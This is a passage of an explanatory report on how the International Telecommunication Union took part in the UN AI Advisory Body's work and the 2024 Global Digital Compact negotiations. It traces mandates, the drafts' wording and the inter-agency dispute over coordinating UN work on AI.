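# The ITU's Part in the UN's AI Advisory Body and Global Digital Compact

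## The ITU and the two UN processes of 2023 and 2024

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialized agency for digital technologies. In 2023 and 2024 it contributed to two UN processes that shaped the organization's plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI). The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a panel of 39 experts, studied AI governance for UN Secretary-General António Guterres and delivered its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. UN member states also negotiated the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation, and adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future.

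The ITU did not run the AI Advisory Body or the Global Digital Compact process. It wanted a role in the institutions that would come out of them, but its mandate on AI was fairly narrow and a newer UN office in New York had overlapping ambitions.

### The agency and its members

The ITU is an organization of states founded on a treaty. ITU (2026) counts 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations that take part in its work. Its staff and members coordinate the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, write international technical standards and try to extend affordable connections to people who lack them. Each of these jobs has its own bureau, led by an elected director. The headquarters have been in Geneva since 1949, and the agency keeps a liaison office at UN Headquarters in New York, according to ITU's history page.

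Member states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which elects the top officials and adopts resolutions that direct their work. Between conferences, a smaller ITU Council receives the secretariat's reports. At the 2022 conference in Bucharest, governments elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as Secretary-General with 139 of 172 votes (ITU, 2022). She took office on 1 January 2023, and member states re-elected her to a second term in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026).

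A statement that "the ITU" supports something can leave unclear who holds the view. Bogdan-Martin and her staff form the secretariat, and their speeches and submissions do not commit any government. Member states take positions as a body only when they adopt a text, such as a Plenipotentiary resolution. The secretariat also helps write papers with other UN agencies. These papers record what many organizations could accept and should not be treated as ITU policy.

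### What Resolution 214 allows

ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) states the position on AI that its members held when the two UN processes began. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group, described it in *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* as the ITU's first resolution specifically on AI. The secretariat and the study groups were already working on AI before the resolution. Since 2017 the ITU had been looking for practical uses of AI, and it convened AI for Good, a platform best known for its Geneva summit, with more than 40 other UN agencies. The study groups were examining AI in communications networks. The standards work has since grown, and Access Partnership's *Access Alert Takeaways ITU Council Meeting 2025* (2025) puts the total at over 315 AI standards by mid-2025, developed mainly with ITU members and with the two other big international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

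The governments that drafted the resolution seem to have wanted it narrow. It grew out of one proposal from the United States and Canada and another from European states, according to Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* in CircleID. The European draft, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Support of Telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), came from CEPT, the conference of European postal and telecommunications administrations. Its title limited the subject to AI that supports networks and development (ICTs are information and communication technologies). Delegates in Bucharest agreed to work on a text but were wary of duplicating what others had done, according to *The ITU’s Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022) by the consultancy Access Partnership.

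In the operative part, the members authorized the ITU to do two kinds of work "within its mandate and core competencies". The ITU should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and ICTs, including studies, information-sharing and training on how AI can make networks more efficient. It should also foster the telecommunications environment needed to deploy AI.

The instructions also require the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI that serve sustainable development, with AI for Good named as an example. She must help developing countries in particular to share information and advice about deploying AI in support of telecommunications. She may look for opportunities to cooperate with other organizations, and she must report on this work to the Council every year.

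The resolution does not authorize the ITU to regulate AI, assess the dangers of advanced models or set ethical principles for them. It does not contain the words "governance", "safety" or "ethics". Its preamble lists other organizations already active on AI, including UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the OECD and a joint committee of ISO and IEC, so it is hard to argue that the members saw the ITU as the lead agency for AI in general.

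However, the limit is imprecise. "AI related to telecommunications/ICTs" could cover a great deal, since almost every AI system runs on computers and networks, and the clause on cooperation does not list permitted partners or subjects. The resolution also does not ban governance work outright. Rutkowski reports that in 2026 the United States proposed amendments that would prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, which suggests that it did not think the 2022 wording already prohibited such work.

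The secretariat could therefore safely claim a role in standards, connectivity, training and practical applications. It needed some other basis for claiming that it should help run the UN's assessment of AI risks or its talks on AI rules.

### Two processes with one deadline

Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He proposed the Compact a year later in *Our Common Agenda*, a report responding to a declaration that member states had made for the UN's 75th anniversary. In May 2023 he developed both proposals further in a policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023), which relied on ITU statistics to describe who is and is not online.

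The two processes then ran differently. Guterres convened the Advisory Body himself, and its members wrote the reports. The UN General Assembly was responsible for the Compact, and its president appointed two ambassadors in New York as "co-facilitators" to consult, draft and guide the talks among governments. Most of the Compact dates below, up to May 2024, come from ITU's *Global Digital Compact (GDC)* (2024), a report by Bogdan-Martin to the ITU Council. The Advisory Body dates come from the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

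| Date | Advisory Body | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | | Guterres proposes a compact in *Our Common Agenda* |
| October 2022 | | The ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda become co-facilitators |
| January–June 2023 | | Co-facilitators hold consultations and thematic sessions in New York |
| May 2023 | Guterres's policy brief proposes an AI advisory board | The same brief sets out his ideas for the Compact |
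| October 2023 | Guterres launches the body on the 26th, for 12 months | Zambia's ambassador takes over from Rwanda's |
| December 2023 | Interim report | |
| February–March 2024 | Consultations under way | New round of consultations |
| 1 April 2024 | | Co-facilitators release the first full text, the Zero Draft |
| 2–3 May 2024 | | Governments hold the first reading |
| September 2024 | Final report | Member states adopt the Compact at the Summit of the Future |

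The shared deadline was deliberate. World leaders were to adopt the Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* noted at the launch that the Advisory Body's recommendations were meant to inform both the summit and the negotiations. A full 12 months would have run past the summit, so the experts had to finish early. They produced the interim report in under two months and the final one in under three, with about five months of consultation in between.

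The two processes were less closely linked than their dates suggest. By 1 April 2024, when the Advisory Body had published only its interim report, the Compact's co-facilitators had already put an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue into the Zero Draft. An agency that hoped to influence the design of these bodies could not wait until September, because the months from late 2023 to the spring of 2024 mattered more.

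### Who could write, speak and vote

No UN agency had a seat on the Advisory Body. The UN chose the 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, and they served in a personal capacity. According to the foreword of the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report represents a majority consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. An outside organization like the ITU could try to influence the report by sending evidence and joining consultations, but neither it nor any government could block any of the text.

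Governments controlled the wording of the Compact. The co-facilitators wrote the drafts, but after the Zero Draft they invited only member states to submit text, through a UN online platform, by 25 April 2024. Other interested parties could attend a virtual meeting on 24 April, where the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General delivered a statement. Bogdan-Martin also gave keynote remarks in the 2023 sessions, her staff filed written input and helped prepare Guterres's policy brief, and the ITU hosted meetings for the co-facilitators in Geneva. All of this could influence governments, but the secretariat had no vote.

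This arrangement dates from when the ITU joined the UN system. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Agreement between the United Nations and the International Telecommunications Union* (1947) allows the ITU to attend Assembly meetings for consultation on telecommunications. The ITU may also join discussions in the Assembly's main committees on matters in its field, but "without vote". The UN Secretariat must circulate the ITU's written statements. The Assembly approved the agreement on 15 November 1947, according to the catalogue entry for United Nations and ITU's *Agreement between the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union* (1947).

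The agreement also protects the ITU. When the UN makes a formal recommendation, the ITU must submit it to its own competent organ, "for such action as may seem proper", and report back. The General Assembly can therefore ask the ITU to take on work, but only the ITU's members can change its mandate.

Those members are, with very few exceptions, the same states that sit in the General Assembly. But diplomats posted to the UN in New York negotiated the Compact, while telecommunications administrations play a large role in ITU business. So a government could help write a cautious AI resolution in Bucharest and take a different view of the ITU in New York, or no view at all.

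### Partners in Geneva and an office in New York

A narrow AI mandate and a right to speak would give the ITU only limited influence, so its place in older UN arrangements mattered. The most important of these was the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which governments held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The summit produced a list of "action lines", or fields of work, which UN agencies divided among themselves. The World Health Organization took e-health, for example, and the Food and Agriculture Organization took e-agriculture. The ITU has a leading part in this follow-up and organizes the WSIS Forum with UNESCO and the UN's development and trade bodies, according to a comparison by Digital Watch. The General Assembly was due to review the whole process in 2025. If governments decided to carry out the Compact through WSIS, much of the work would go through Geneva,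 where the ITU was already established.

The agencies coordinate their WSIS work through the United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS). In the Compact consultations, UNGIS stressed the importance of WSIS and called for stronger use of existing UN institutions. This position suited the ITU, but the agencies took it jointly, and many governments shared it for their own reasons. Worry about duplication was also common outside government. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, told Bogdan-Martin that the Compact might create a process parallel to WSIS.

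The ITU's claim to a role in AI as such came more from the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI than from WSIS or UNGIS. A committee of senior UN officials created the group in October 2020, with the ITU and UNESCO as joint leaders. The history in *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, from CEB, the board of heads of UN organizations, shows that the group had a broad subject but a modest remit. Its members were to exchange information, build up the UN's own capacity and help agencies to support governments. In 2022 the group drew up principles for the ethical use of AI inside the UN system, and in 2023 it began a white paper on AI governance that the UN system later offered to the Advisory Body. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* gives the membership as more than 50 UN entities. As co-chair, the ITU secretariat could work on AI governance in a way that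 Resolution 214 alone would hardly have supported, but it could not present the results as the view of the ITU's member states.

The office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office) was small and new, but it was in New York, close to Guterres and to the diplomats negotiating the Compact, and it worked on both processes. It ran the online consultation on the Compact in early 2023. It also housed the Advisory Body's secretariat, according to *UN Announces High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a UN announcement carried by PM Global.

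Relations between the two were friendly in public. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, came to the ITU's Bucharest conference in 2022 and, in the ITU interview *Establishing the Global Digital Compact*, called the ITU "a premier partner" in building the Compact. Gill expected the ITU to lead much of their joint work. They were already partners in Giga, a project to connect every school to the internet. However, Gill was a guest speaking to the host's own news service, and added that member states would decide what the Compact contained.

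Coordination was the source of friction, because both the ITU and the Tech Envoy's office could claim it as their role. The Zero Draft proposed making the Tech Envoy's office permanent and having it coordinate digital work across the UN, including international initiatives on AI governance. The co-facilitators told governments that this would complement UNGIS, but from Geneva it could just as well look like a second coordinator with better access to New York. The Internet Governance Project's *Backgrounder WSIS and the UN Institutional Landscape* (2025) describes the wider contest as UN organs competing for influence, resources and relevance.

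The New York side had a real argument that went beyond jurisdiction. Isabel De Sola, speaking for the office after the Compact's adoption, pointed out that the subjects at the top of the office's agenda since 2022, including AI safety and data governance, were hard to imagine when governments negotiated WSIS. That is hard to dispute. The ITU and many of its allies pushed back on the separate question of whether new subjects call for a new office or only for new work by existing agencies.

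## What the ITU gave the Advisory Body and what the final report gave the ITU

The Advisory Body had to decide whether AI required a new UN office or only new work by existing agencies. Its final report recommended an AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. It offered the ITU several supporting roles, the strongest in technical standards. Some of the evidence for the new office came from the agencies' own white paper, which the ITU had helped to lead.

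### Meetings, standards sessions and a survey

ITU (2024) listed the secretariat's dealings with the Advisory Body in a briefing for the ITU Council on 6 June 2024. The ITU had hosted members of the body in Geneva in March. The briefing also listed members' attendance at that year's AI for Good summit and two "deep dives" on standards with ISO and IEC. The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI had also submitted its white paper.

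These contributions gave the ITU access, but many other organizations gained access the same way. The UN AI Advisory Body counted more than 40 consultation meetings in 2024, 18 deep dives with over 500 experts, and more than 250 written submissions. The full body met in person only three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore, so the March visit was probably its Geneva plenary and the ITU's best chance to address the members together. The AI for Good summit on 29–31 May was less useful for this because the Advisory Body was meeting in Singapore on 29 May, and many members must have missed at least the opening.

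The ITU helped again in August, when the Tech Envoy's office surveyed experts about the benefits they expected from AI. The office found respondents through the networks of the ITU's AI for Good and of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It invited over 1,000 people, and 121 from 38 countries replied. About 70% thought AI was likely to have a major positive impact on scientific discovery in richer countries within three years, but only 28% thought so for poorer countries. The survey closed on 21 August, ten days before the report was due, and its results appear mainly in a discussion of AI and development. The ITU's help in finding respondents is unlikely to have affected the proposals for new institutions.

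### The agencies' white paper

The most substantial input was the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). In October 2023 two committees of senior UN officials asked the Working Group to write this analysis of the institutions and international rules that the UN system already had and could use to govern AI. The group shared preliminary findings with the Advisory Body's co-chairs in December 2023 and finished the paper in time for a committee session in March 2024, which the Advisory Body lists among its consultations.

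The paper represents the more than 40 UN entities then in the group, not only the ITU. It often mentions the ITU's standards work and AI for Good, as well as the programmes of UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization (ILO).

Most of the findings rest on a survey of the agencies. The UN AI Advisory Body reports that 44 of 57 entities replied, while the white paper puts the number at 45. The group also interviewed experts from 10 entities and reviewed existing research. The respondents were describing their own work, and the white paper states that it did not try to judge the quality of the instruments, so the findings are a good inventory of the instruments but weak evidence that they work.

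The paper covers the instruments that UN bodies already have, the functions that AI governance would need, and lessons from how UN bodies make and update rules.

The agencies identified more than 50 instruments that apply to AI or to related subjects such as data and cybersecurity. Human rights treaties bind the states that have joined them, whatever technology is involved. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted, deals with AI directly but is not binding. ITU standards are also voluntary unless national law or the ITU's radio rules make them compulsory. The agencies expected technical standards to influence how companies build AI, for example by setting requirements for robustness. But they thought that market forces might not be enough to produce standards for basic research, and that standards bodies needed to do more to include civil society and the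 global South.

In its work on functions, the group studied organizations that people often propose as models for governing AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses scientific evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how states oversee aviation safety. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money for research that few countries could afford alone. The group concluded that no single model would fit AI and that several entities should share the work.

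Its example was cybersecurity. The ITU helps countries set up teams that respond to computer attacks, the UN drugs and crime office deals with cybercrime, the human rights office with the effects on rights, and the disarmament office with the conduct of states. The authors regarded this as a successful division of labour but offered no measure of how well it works.

The lessons on rule-making concern inclusion and speed. The ITU's fast-track procedure can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks, but the authors warned that flexibility in a small programme differs from flexibility in a process involving every member state.

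The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination paper mainly advised building on what exists, through "a decentralized network of networks governance approach". It recommended presenting the agencies' instruments to governments as a single toolbox, linking the websites on which agencies track AI policy, and hiring more technical experts. It also suggested "sandboxes", controlled settings in which governments and others could develop common ways to assess AI risks. It did not recommend a central AI office.

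### Seven recommendations and the ITU's place in them

The Advisory Body meant its seven recommendations to fill three gaps in AI governance. Many countries had no part in it, and 118 were not parties to any of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Existing efforts were poorly coordinated, and commitments often lacked follow-through.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Role named for the ITU |
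|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 30–50 independent experts would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | One of the agencies that could supply support staff |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others would meet twice a year to compare approaches | AI for Good as an additional venue; expertise on standards and on AI for development |
| AI standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps | Joint leadership of a first summit; help in setting up the exchange |
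| Capacity development network | UN-affiliated centres would share expertise, computing power and data | None specified, though existing ITU programmes serve as an example |
| Global fund for AI | Public and private donors would help countries that lack computing power, data and tools | None |
| Global AI data framework | A UN-led process would set principles for the data used to train AI | None |
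| AI office | A small office would support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General | Seconded staff; joint leadership of a steering committee |

Most of the ITU's roles are optional and shared. The scientific panel would get its support team from the AI office and from agencies "such as" the ITU and UNESCO, but would reach its findings independently. The report lists AI for Good with the Internet Governance Forum, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics and UNCTAD's eWeek as places for further discussion. The ITU would not host the formal policy dialogue. Staff seconded from the ITU would strengthen the AI office, which would report to the Secretary-General.

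The UN AI Advisory Body treated standards differently. It proposed that the ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE "could jointly lead" a first AI standards summit, with annual meetings to follow, "if appropriately agreed", but did not specify who would have to agree. It also expected the AI office, in its first year, to help these organizations set up the standards exchange, so they would do much of the work themselves. This suited the ITU well, because Resolution 214 already allowed work of this kind where it relates to telecommunications.

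The proposal also criticized the standards bodies. The experts counted 117 AI standards adopted by the four organizations by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018. But they found that terms like "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions, few agreed standards dealt with energy use, and standard-setters gave too little attention to human rights. They therefore wanted the UN human rights office, UNESCO, the ILO, the OECD and others involved too. Under this plan, the ITU would have to share the lead with three organizations outside the UN and work with several others that might question its standards.

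It is hard to tell how much the standards sessions of May 2024 contributed to this result. The interim report of December 2023 had listed developing and harmonizing standards among the functions that AI governance might need. The final proposal gave the UN a narrower role as a clearing house and forum that would not add more standards. The ITU, ISO and IEC had an interest in that change, since a new UN standard-setter would have competed with them, but the Advisory Body did not attribute it to any particular consultation.

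Jointly leading the steering committee is the other role that could have given the ITU some authority. The AI office, the ITU, UNCTAD, UNESCO and other organizations would lead the committee together and review progress every three months. But the committee appears only in a list of possible functions and first-year tasks, not in the text of the recommendation on the office. The ITU could also have struggled to direct the committee's work with so many joint leaders.

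### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

Guterres had asked the experts to consider a much larger institution. Their terms of reference allowed them to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, including its functions, form and timing. Some participants in the consultations wanted an agency with "muscle and teeth". The experts decided not to recommend one for now.

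Part of the experts' reasoning was political. The UN AI Advisory Body found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organization. Commenters on the interim report had also argued that an agency needs rules to enforce, so states would have to agree on treaty obligations first. The experts preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

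They also thought the usual comparisons were weak. The IAEA deals with specific materials, and states control much of the equipment needed to use them. AI has far more uses, and private companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the experts did not expect this to be true of AI weapons. Aviation is an imperfect model too, because civilian aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones. The agencies had similarly argued in the white paper that inspectors can check an aircraft or a ship before it enters service, but AI systems are spread widely and some are open for anyone to use.

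The experts acknowledged that this position has a weakness, which is that AI moves so fast that governments could respond too late if they wait for a threat to appear. They suggested several signs that might justify an agency, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and indications of "superintelligence". The scientific panel could watch for these signs, and member states would decide whether to start a formal process.

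For the ITU, this removed the prospect of a new specialized agency with its own AI mandate, but it left open who should coordinate the existing agencies.

### The argument for an AI office

The UN AI Advisory Body began its case for the office with the inventory in the agencies' white paper. From it, the body identified 27 instruments in particular fields that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding. Another 29 documents from the UN and related organizations deal specifically with AI, and none is binding. The agencies had presented their inventory as proof that the UN system was active on AI. The Advisory Body agreed, but thought the responses had developed separately in each field without an overall strategy. It expected this to lead to overlaps and make it harder for the efforts to work together.

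They then explained why the agencies could not fix this on their own. Each has a specific mandate, so none covers AI governance as a whole. The ministries that deal with each agency are specialized as well. The ITU works mainly with telecommunications or digital ministries, UNESCO with ministries of education, science and culture, and the ILO with labour ministries. Giving one agency a wider mandate would not by itself involve a government's other ministries.

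The experts argued that national governments had faced the same problem, and that several had responded with AI offices or safety institutes that work across fields. They said the UN needed a similar central office to connect the various efforts and let the UN system "speak with one voice". It should be in the Secretariat, they argued, because an office under the Secretary-General would have links to the whole UN system without belonging to one part of it. A single office would also cost less to run than separate support teams in different organizations, and it could use the UN's existing funding and administrative arrangements.

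The point about mandates is the strongest part of the argument, and the ITU illustrates it well. If the ITU had tried to coordinate UN work on AI in policing, for example, it would have had neither the mandate under Resolution 214 nor the right officials.

The argument for a new office is weaker, because even if no single agency can cover AI, the agencies might do so together, and the Working Group existed for such joint work. In arguing for an office, the experts did not discuss whether a stronger Working Group could do the job. There were reasons to doubt it, since its remit was modest and its leaders came from two of the agencies that needed coordinating, but the experts did not give them. They also gave no figures to support the claim about costs.

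The recommendation's origin also calls for some caution, because Gill's office served as the Advisory Body's secretariat and Gill was a member, presumably as the "member Secretary" that the terms of reference provided for. This does not show that Gill steered the outcome. The other 38 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and the recommendation did not name the Tech Envoy's office as the basis for the new office.

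### How far the office and the network differ

The white paper and the final report take similar positions. Both reject a single institution that would do everything, favour leaving the agencies to work in their own fields, and call for better coordination. The Advisory Body calls its design a "networked institutional approach", with the office as a hub where necessary.

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination paper and the Advisory Body differed over who should connect the network. The paper relied on "established governance structures and coordination mechanisms", which would have kept the task with the agencies and their joint bodies. The Advisory Body gave it to a new office that would report directly to the Secretary-General. That choice would also affect who advised the Secretary-General on AI and who spoke for the UN system.

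Under the terms of reference, the experts were to avoid duplicating existing forums, use existing partners and respect current UN structures. They followed this instruction fairly closely on standards, leaving existing organizations in the lead. They could also defend the policy dialogue as consistent with these terms, because no UN forum had a mandate to bring all governments together regularly on AI governance. They wanted the office to draw first on existing UN staff and resources.

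Some of the office's proposed tasks were harder to reconcile with the instruction. The experts suggested it could collect examples of AI laws, policies and institutions from around the world. According to the white paper, the UN's disarmament research institute already ran a portal listing countries' AI policies, and UNESCO had recently launched an observatory on AI ethics and governance with the ITU and other partners. The agencies had recommended linking and expanding such services. The experts said the office should work with existing efforts, but the only one they named for this task was the OECD's. They also did not say whether the Working Group would continue alongside the office, report to it or become part of it.

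## The ITU in the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact

Governments negotiating the Compact also had to decide whether AI needed new UN institutions. The ITU, which had joined the process in early 2023, mainly wanted the Compact to help connect people to the internet and asked for very little on AI.

### What the ITU asked for in 2023

In spring 2023 the ITU sent a written submission to the Tech Envoy's online consultation. It covered four of the seven topics that Guterres had suggested for the Compact: connectivity, fragmentation of the internet, human rights online and AI. Connectivity came first, with eight principles (affordability and security among them) and seven commitments, such as more investment and better statistics. A long annex described the ITU's programmes, most of which were also about connectivity.

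The part on AI consists almost entirely of texts that others had already agreed. Its principles come from the non-binding Opinion 4 of the World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum, which the ITU held in December 2021. Opinion 4 supports responsible development of AI, fair access to its benefits and cooperation on problems such as reliability and transparency. The ITU added guidelines that national regulators had adopted at its Global Symposium for Regulators. These recommend combining formal rules with self-regulation and suggest tools such as regulatory sandboxes and ethical frameworks. The ITU also cited Resolution 214 for the point that countries must close digital divides to benefit fully from AI.

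The regulators' guidelines go further into AI regulation than Resolution 214 does, so quoting them let the ITU raise the subject without claiming a mandate for it. But the ITU did not propose a new AI institution, ask to lead one, or offer AI for Good as a venue for governments to discuss AI rules. This caution makes sense, since the secretariat could not commit its members to anything new.

The submission was more pointed about WSIS. Another annex reported on two discussions at the WSIS Forum in March 2023, one among about 50 ambassadors in Geneva and the other among some 40 ministers and deputies. The ambassadors wanted to link the Compact, the Summit of the Future and the 2025 WSIS review to avoid duplication. The ministers called WSIS an "existing and well-functioning framework" for development and considered the Compact complementary to it. These officials chose to attend a forum that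 the ITU helps run, so their views are weak evidence of what governments in general wanted.

In *Global Digital Compact Thematic Deep Dive*, Bogdan-Martin (2023) told delegates at the co-facilitators' session on connectivity on 27 March that 2.7 billion people were offline and that building the infrastructure to reach everyone would cost at least $400 billion. She wanted the Compact to build on existing platforms such as WSIS and the Broadband Commission, which the heads of the ITU and UNESCO co-chair. She did not mention AI, though other ITU officials spoke about it during the consultations. Singapore's Mission to the UN (2023) repeated her offline figure in its statement that day.

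The secretariat helped with Guterres's policy brief of May 2023, with mixed results. According to ITU's report to the Council, the brief proposed a role for the ITU and for two of its programmes, Giga and Partner2Connect, which gathers pledges to connect hard-to-reach communities. But the brief also proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum in New York, which could have competed with the WSIS Forum in Geneva.

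### New institutions in the Zero Draft

The co-facilitators left the Digital Cooperation Forum out of the Zero Draft of 1 April 2024, the first version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The draft included four other proposals. Governments would establish an international scientific panel on AI to report every six months and give early warnings if necessary. They would also start an annual dialogue on AI governance with experts from companies, universities, civil society and national AI safety institutes. Guterres would set up a fund for AI and other emerging technologies, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The General Assembly would create an office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate digital work, with a liaison presence in Geneva.

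The draft stated no role for the ITU in any of the four, but it mentioned the agency in three other places. Governments would build on Giga to connect schools, and they would use AI for Good, along with UNESCO and World Health Organization programmes, to build AI skills. They would also ask all UN agencies, including the ITU, to support the Compact's implementation. The draft no longer mentioned Partner2Connect, and its call for standards bodies to harmonize AI standards did not name any organization.

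The ITU's influence is easier to see in the connectivity targets. Bogdan-Martin had cited the goal of broadband costing less than 2% of average national income per person, one of several targets that the ITU and the Tech Envoy's office launched in 2022. The Zero Draft used a stricter version, 2% of the average income of the poorest 40%. The earlier target is a likely source, but the Tech Envoy's office shares the credit for it.

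The Zero Draft must have worried people in Geneva by inviting the 2025 WSIS review to consider "adapting WSIS action lines to reflect Compact commitments and actions". This would have adjusted the older WSIS process to fit the Compact, whereas ministers at the WSIS Forum had wanted the Compact to draw on lessons from WSIS.

### The dispute over duplication

ITU reported that when the co-facilitators presented the Zero Draft on 5 April, some governments, which it did not name, opposed creating new institutions, forums and processes and wanted the UN to strengthen existing ones such as WSIS. Governments also asked for more time, so the co-facilitators postponed the first reading and used a session on 12 April to explain their proposals.

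They compared the planned office with the UN Youth Office, which had grown out of the office of a youth envoy. To show that the new office would complement UNGIS, they proposed that UNGIS keep the WSIS action lines and the office handle follow-up to the Compact and AI governance initiatives.

At a stakeholder session on 24 April, UNGIS welcomed the Zero Draft on behalf of 42 member organizations and did not oppose the office. The ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were its two chairs at the time, according to a presentation by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2024). UNGIS argued that WSIS had incorporated new technologies for 20 years, from e-commerce to cloud computing, and was now doing so with AI and quantum computing. It asked for the Compact's text to reflect the role of UNGIS.

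The case for the co-facilitators' division of labour depended on how far WSIS covered AI. UNGIS had good reason to call WSIS adaptable, but in its statement it listed technologies and gave no example of a WSIS decision about AI. In their reply, as the ITU reported it, the co-facilitators did not explain who would decide if the office and UNGIS disagreed.

The ITU's report to its Council does not describe what the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General told the same session, so it is not evidence that the secretariat backed or opposed the new office.

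Outside groups were also divided. ICT4Peace (2024) was not convinced by the scientific panel, the fund or the proposed review meetings every two years, and wanted governments to justify each. It recommended using WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, engineers and civil society. South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, thought the panel was timely because it could serve as a global early-warning system.

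### How the wording changed

The co-facilitators issued three revisions between May and July. The table compares these drafts with the text that governments adopted in September.

| Subject | Zero Draft (1 April) | Rev 1 (15 May) | Rev 2 (26 June) | Rev 3 (11 July) | Adopted text (22 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards | No organization named | "Building on work by ITU" | Cooperation through the World Standards Cooperation, among others | No organization named | No organization named |
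| AI for Good | Example for building skills | Example for building skills; input to the dialogue | Possible venue for the dialogue | Not named | Not named |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months | Covers other emerging technologies too; no fixed interval | AI only; annual reports | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| AI dialogue | Annual, with experts from many sectors | Annual "contact group" of government experts | Annual, among member states | Governments and stakeholders, beside existing UN meetings | As in Rev 3 |
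| Digital office | Dedicated office with a liaison presence in Geneva | Built on the Tech Envoy's office | Commitment to a "lean office" | Proposal after consulting member states | As in Rev 3 |
| UNGIS | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was the most favourable to the ITU, and the closest it came to having a written role in AI governance. The co-facilitators based the planned connectivity targets on ITU work, which Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) listed among the main changes. They also wanted standards bodies to build on the ITU's work on AI. AI for Good was to connect companies and civil society with the new group of government experts, which had replaced the dialogue.

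These changes probably came from governments, since only they could submit wording, though it is unclear which governments proposed them. The evidence does not support crediting the secretariat. Bogdan-Martin's report to the Council, dated nine days before Rev 1, does not list any wording that the secretariat wanted in the next draft.

Rev 2, another version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), had mixed results for the ITU. It restored the dialogue and allowed governments to hold it alongside the AI for Good Summit. The clause on standards now mentioned the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership of the ITU, ISO and IEC. This fitted the way standards bodies already worked together, but it gave the ITU less prominence than the earlier wording, "building on work by ITU". The clause on skills no longer mentioned AI for Good, UNESCO or the World Health Organization, so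 the co-facilitators were probably shortening it rather than targeting the ITU.

The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) placed the dialogue "in the margins of existing relevant UN conferences and meetings" and again named no organization in its AI standards clause. AI for Good could still be a venue, because the ITU is a UN agency and its summit could count as a UN meeting, but the ITU could no longer point to a clause that named it.

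The co-facilitators also weakened the proposal for a fund. Rev 2 had already dropped the $100 million target, and Rev 3 only invited Guterres to develop financing options for the General Assembly to consider. They were cutting detail and new commitments throughout the AI section, which is another reason not to treat the ITU's losses as a judgement on the agency.

### What the objections changed

The governments that worried about duplication may have helped to weaken the plan for the office, though they did not stop it. The Zero Draft had recommended that the Assembly create the office. Rev 2 went further in one respect by committing directly to establish an office, which would also be a contact point for governments and others. In Rev 3 the co-facilitators removed that commitment and a sentence recognizing Secretary-General Guterres's leadership of the UN's digital work. Instead, he would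 consult member states and then submit a proposal, which would have to cover the office's location and the renewal of its mandate.

The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* shows that the adopted clause kept this wording almost exactly. The office would build on the Tech Envoy's office and work "closely with existing mechanisms", a phrase that first appeared in Rev 2. UNGIS is presumably one of these mechanisms, so the phrase partly met its request. But it gave UNGIS no right to be consulted and did not describe the division of labour that the co-facilitators had promised in April.

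WSIS fared better. Rev 1 dropped the idea of adapting the action lines to the Compact and asked UN agencies to use the WSIS Forum when carrying it out. Rev 3 kept the WSIS Forum, alongside the Internet Governance Forum, as a platform for implementation. Governments also agreed to hold a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in 2027. The review clause invites the agencies that facilitate WSIS action lines to contribute. The ITU is one of these agencies, so it can take part formally even though the clause does not name it.

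### Different reasons for supporting WSIS

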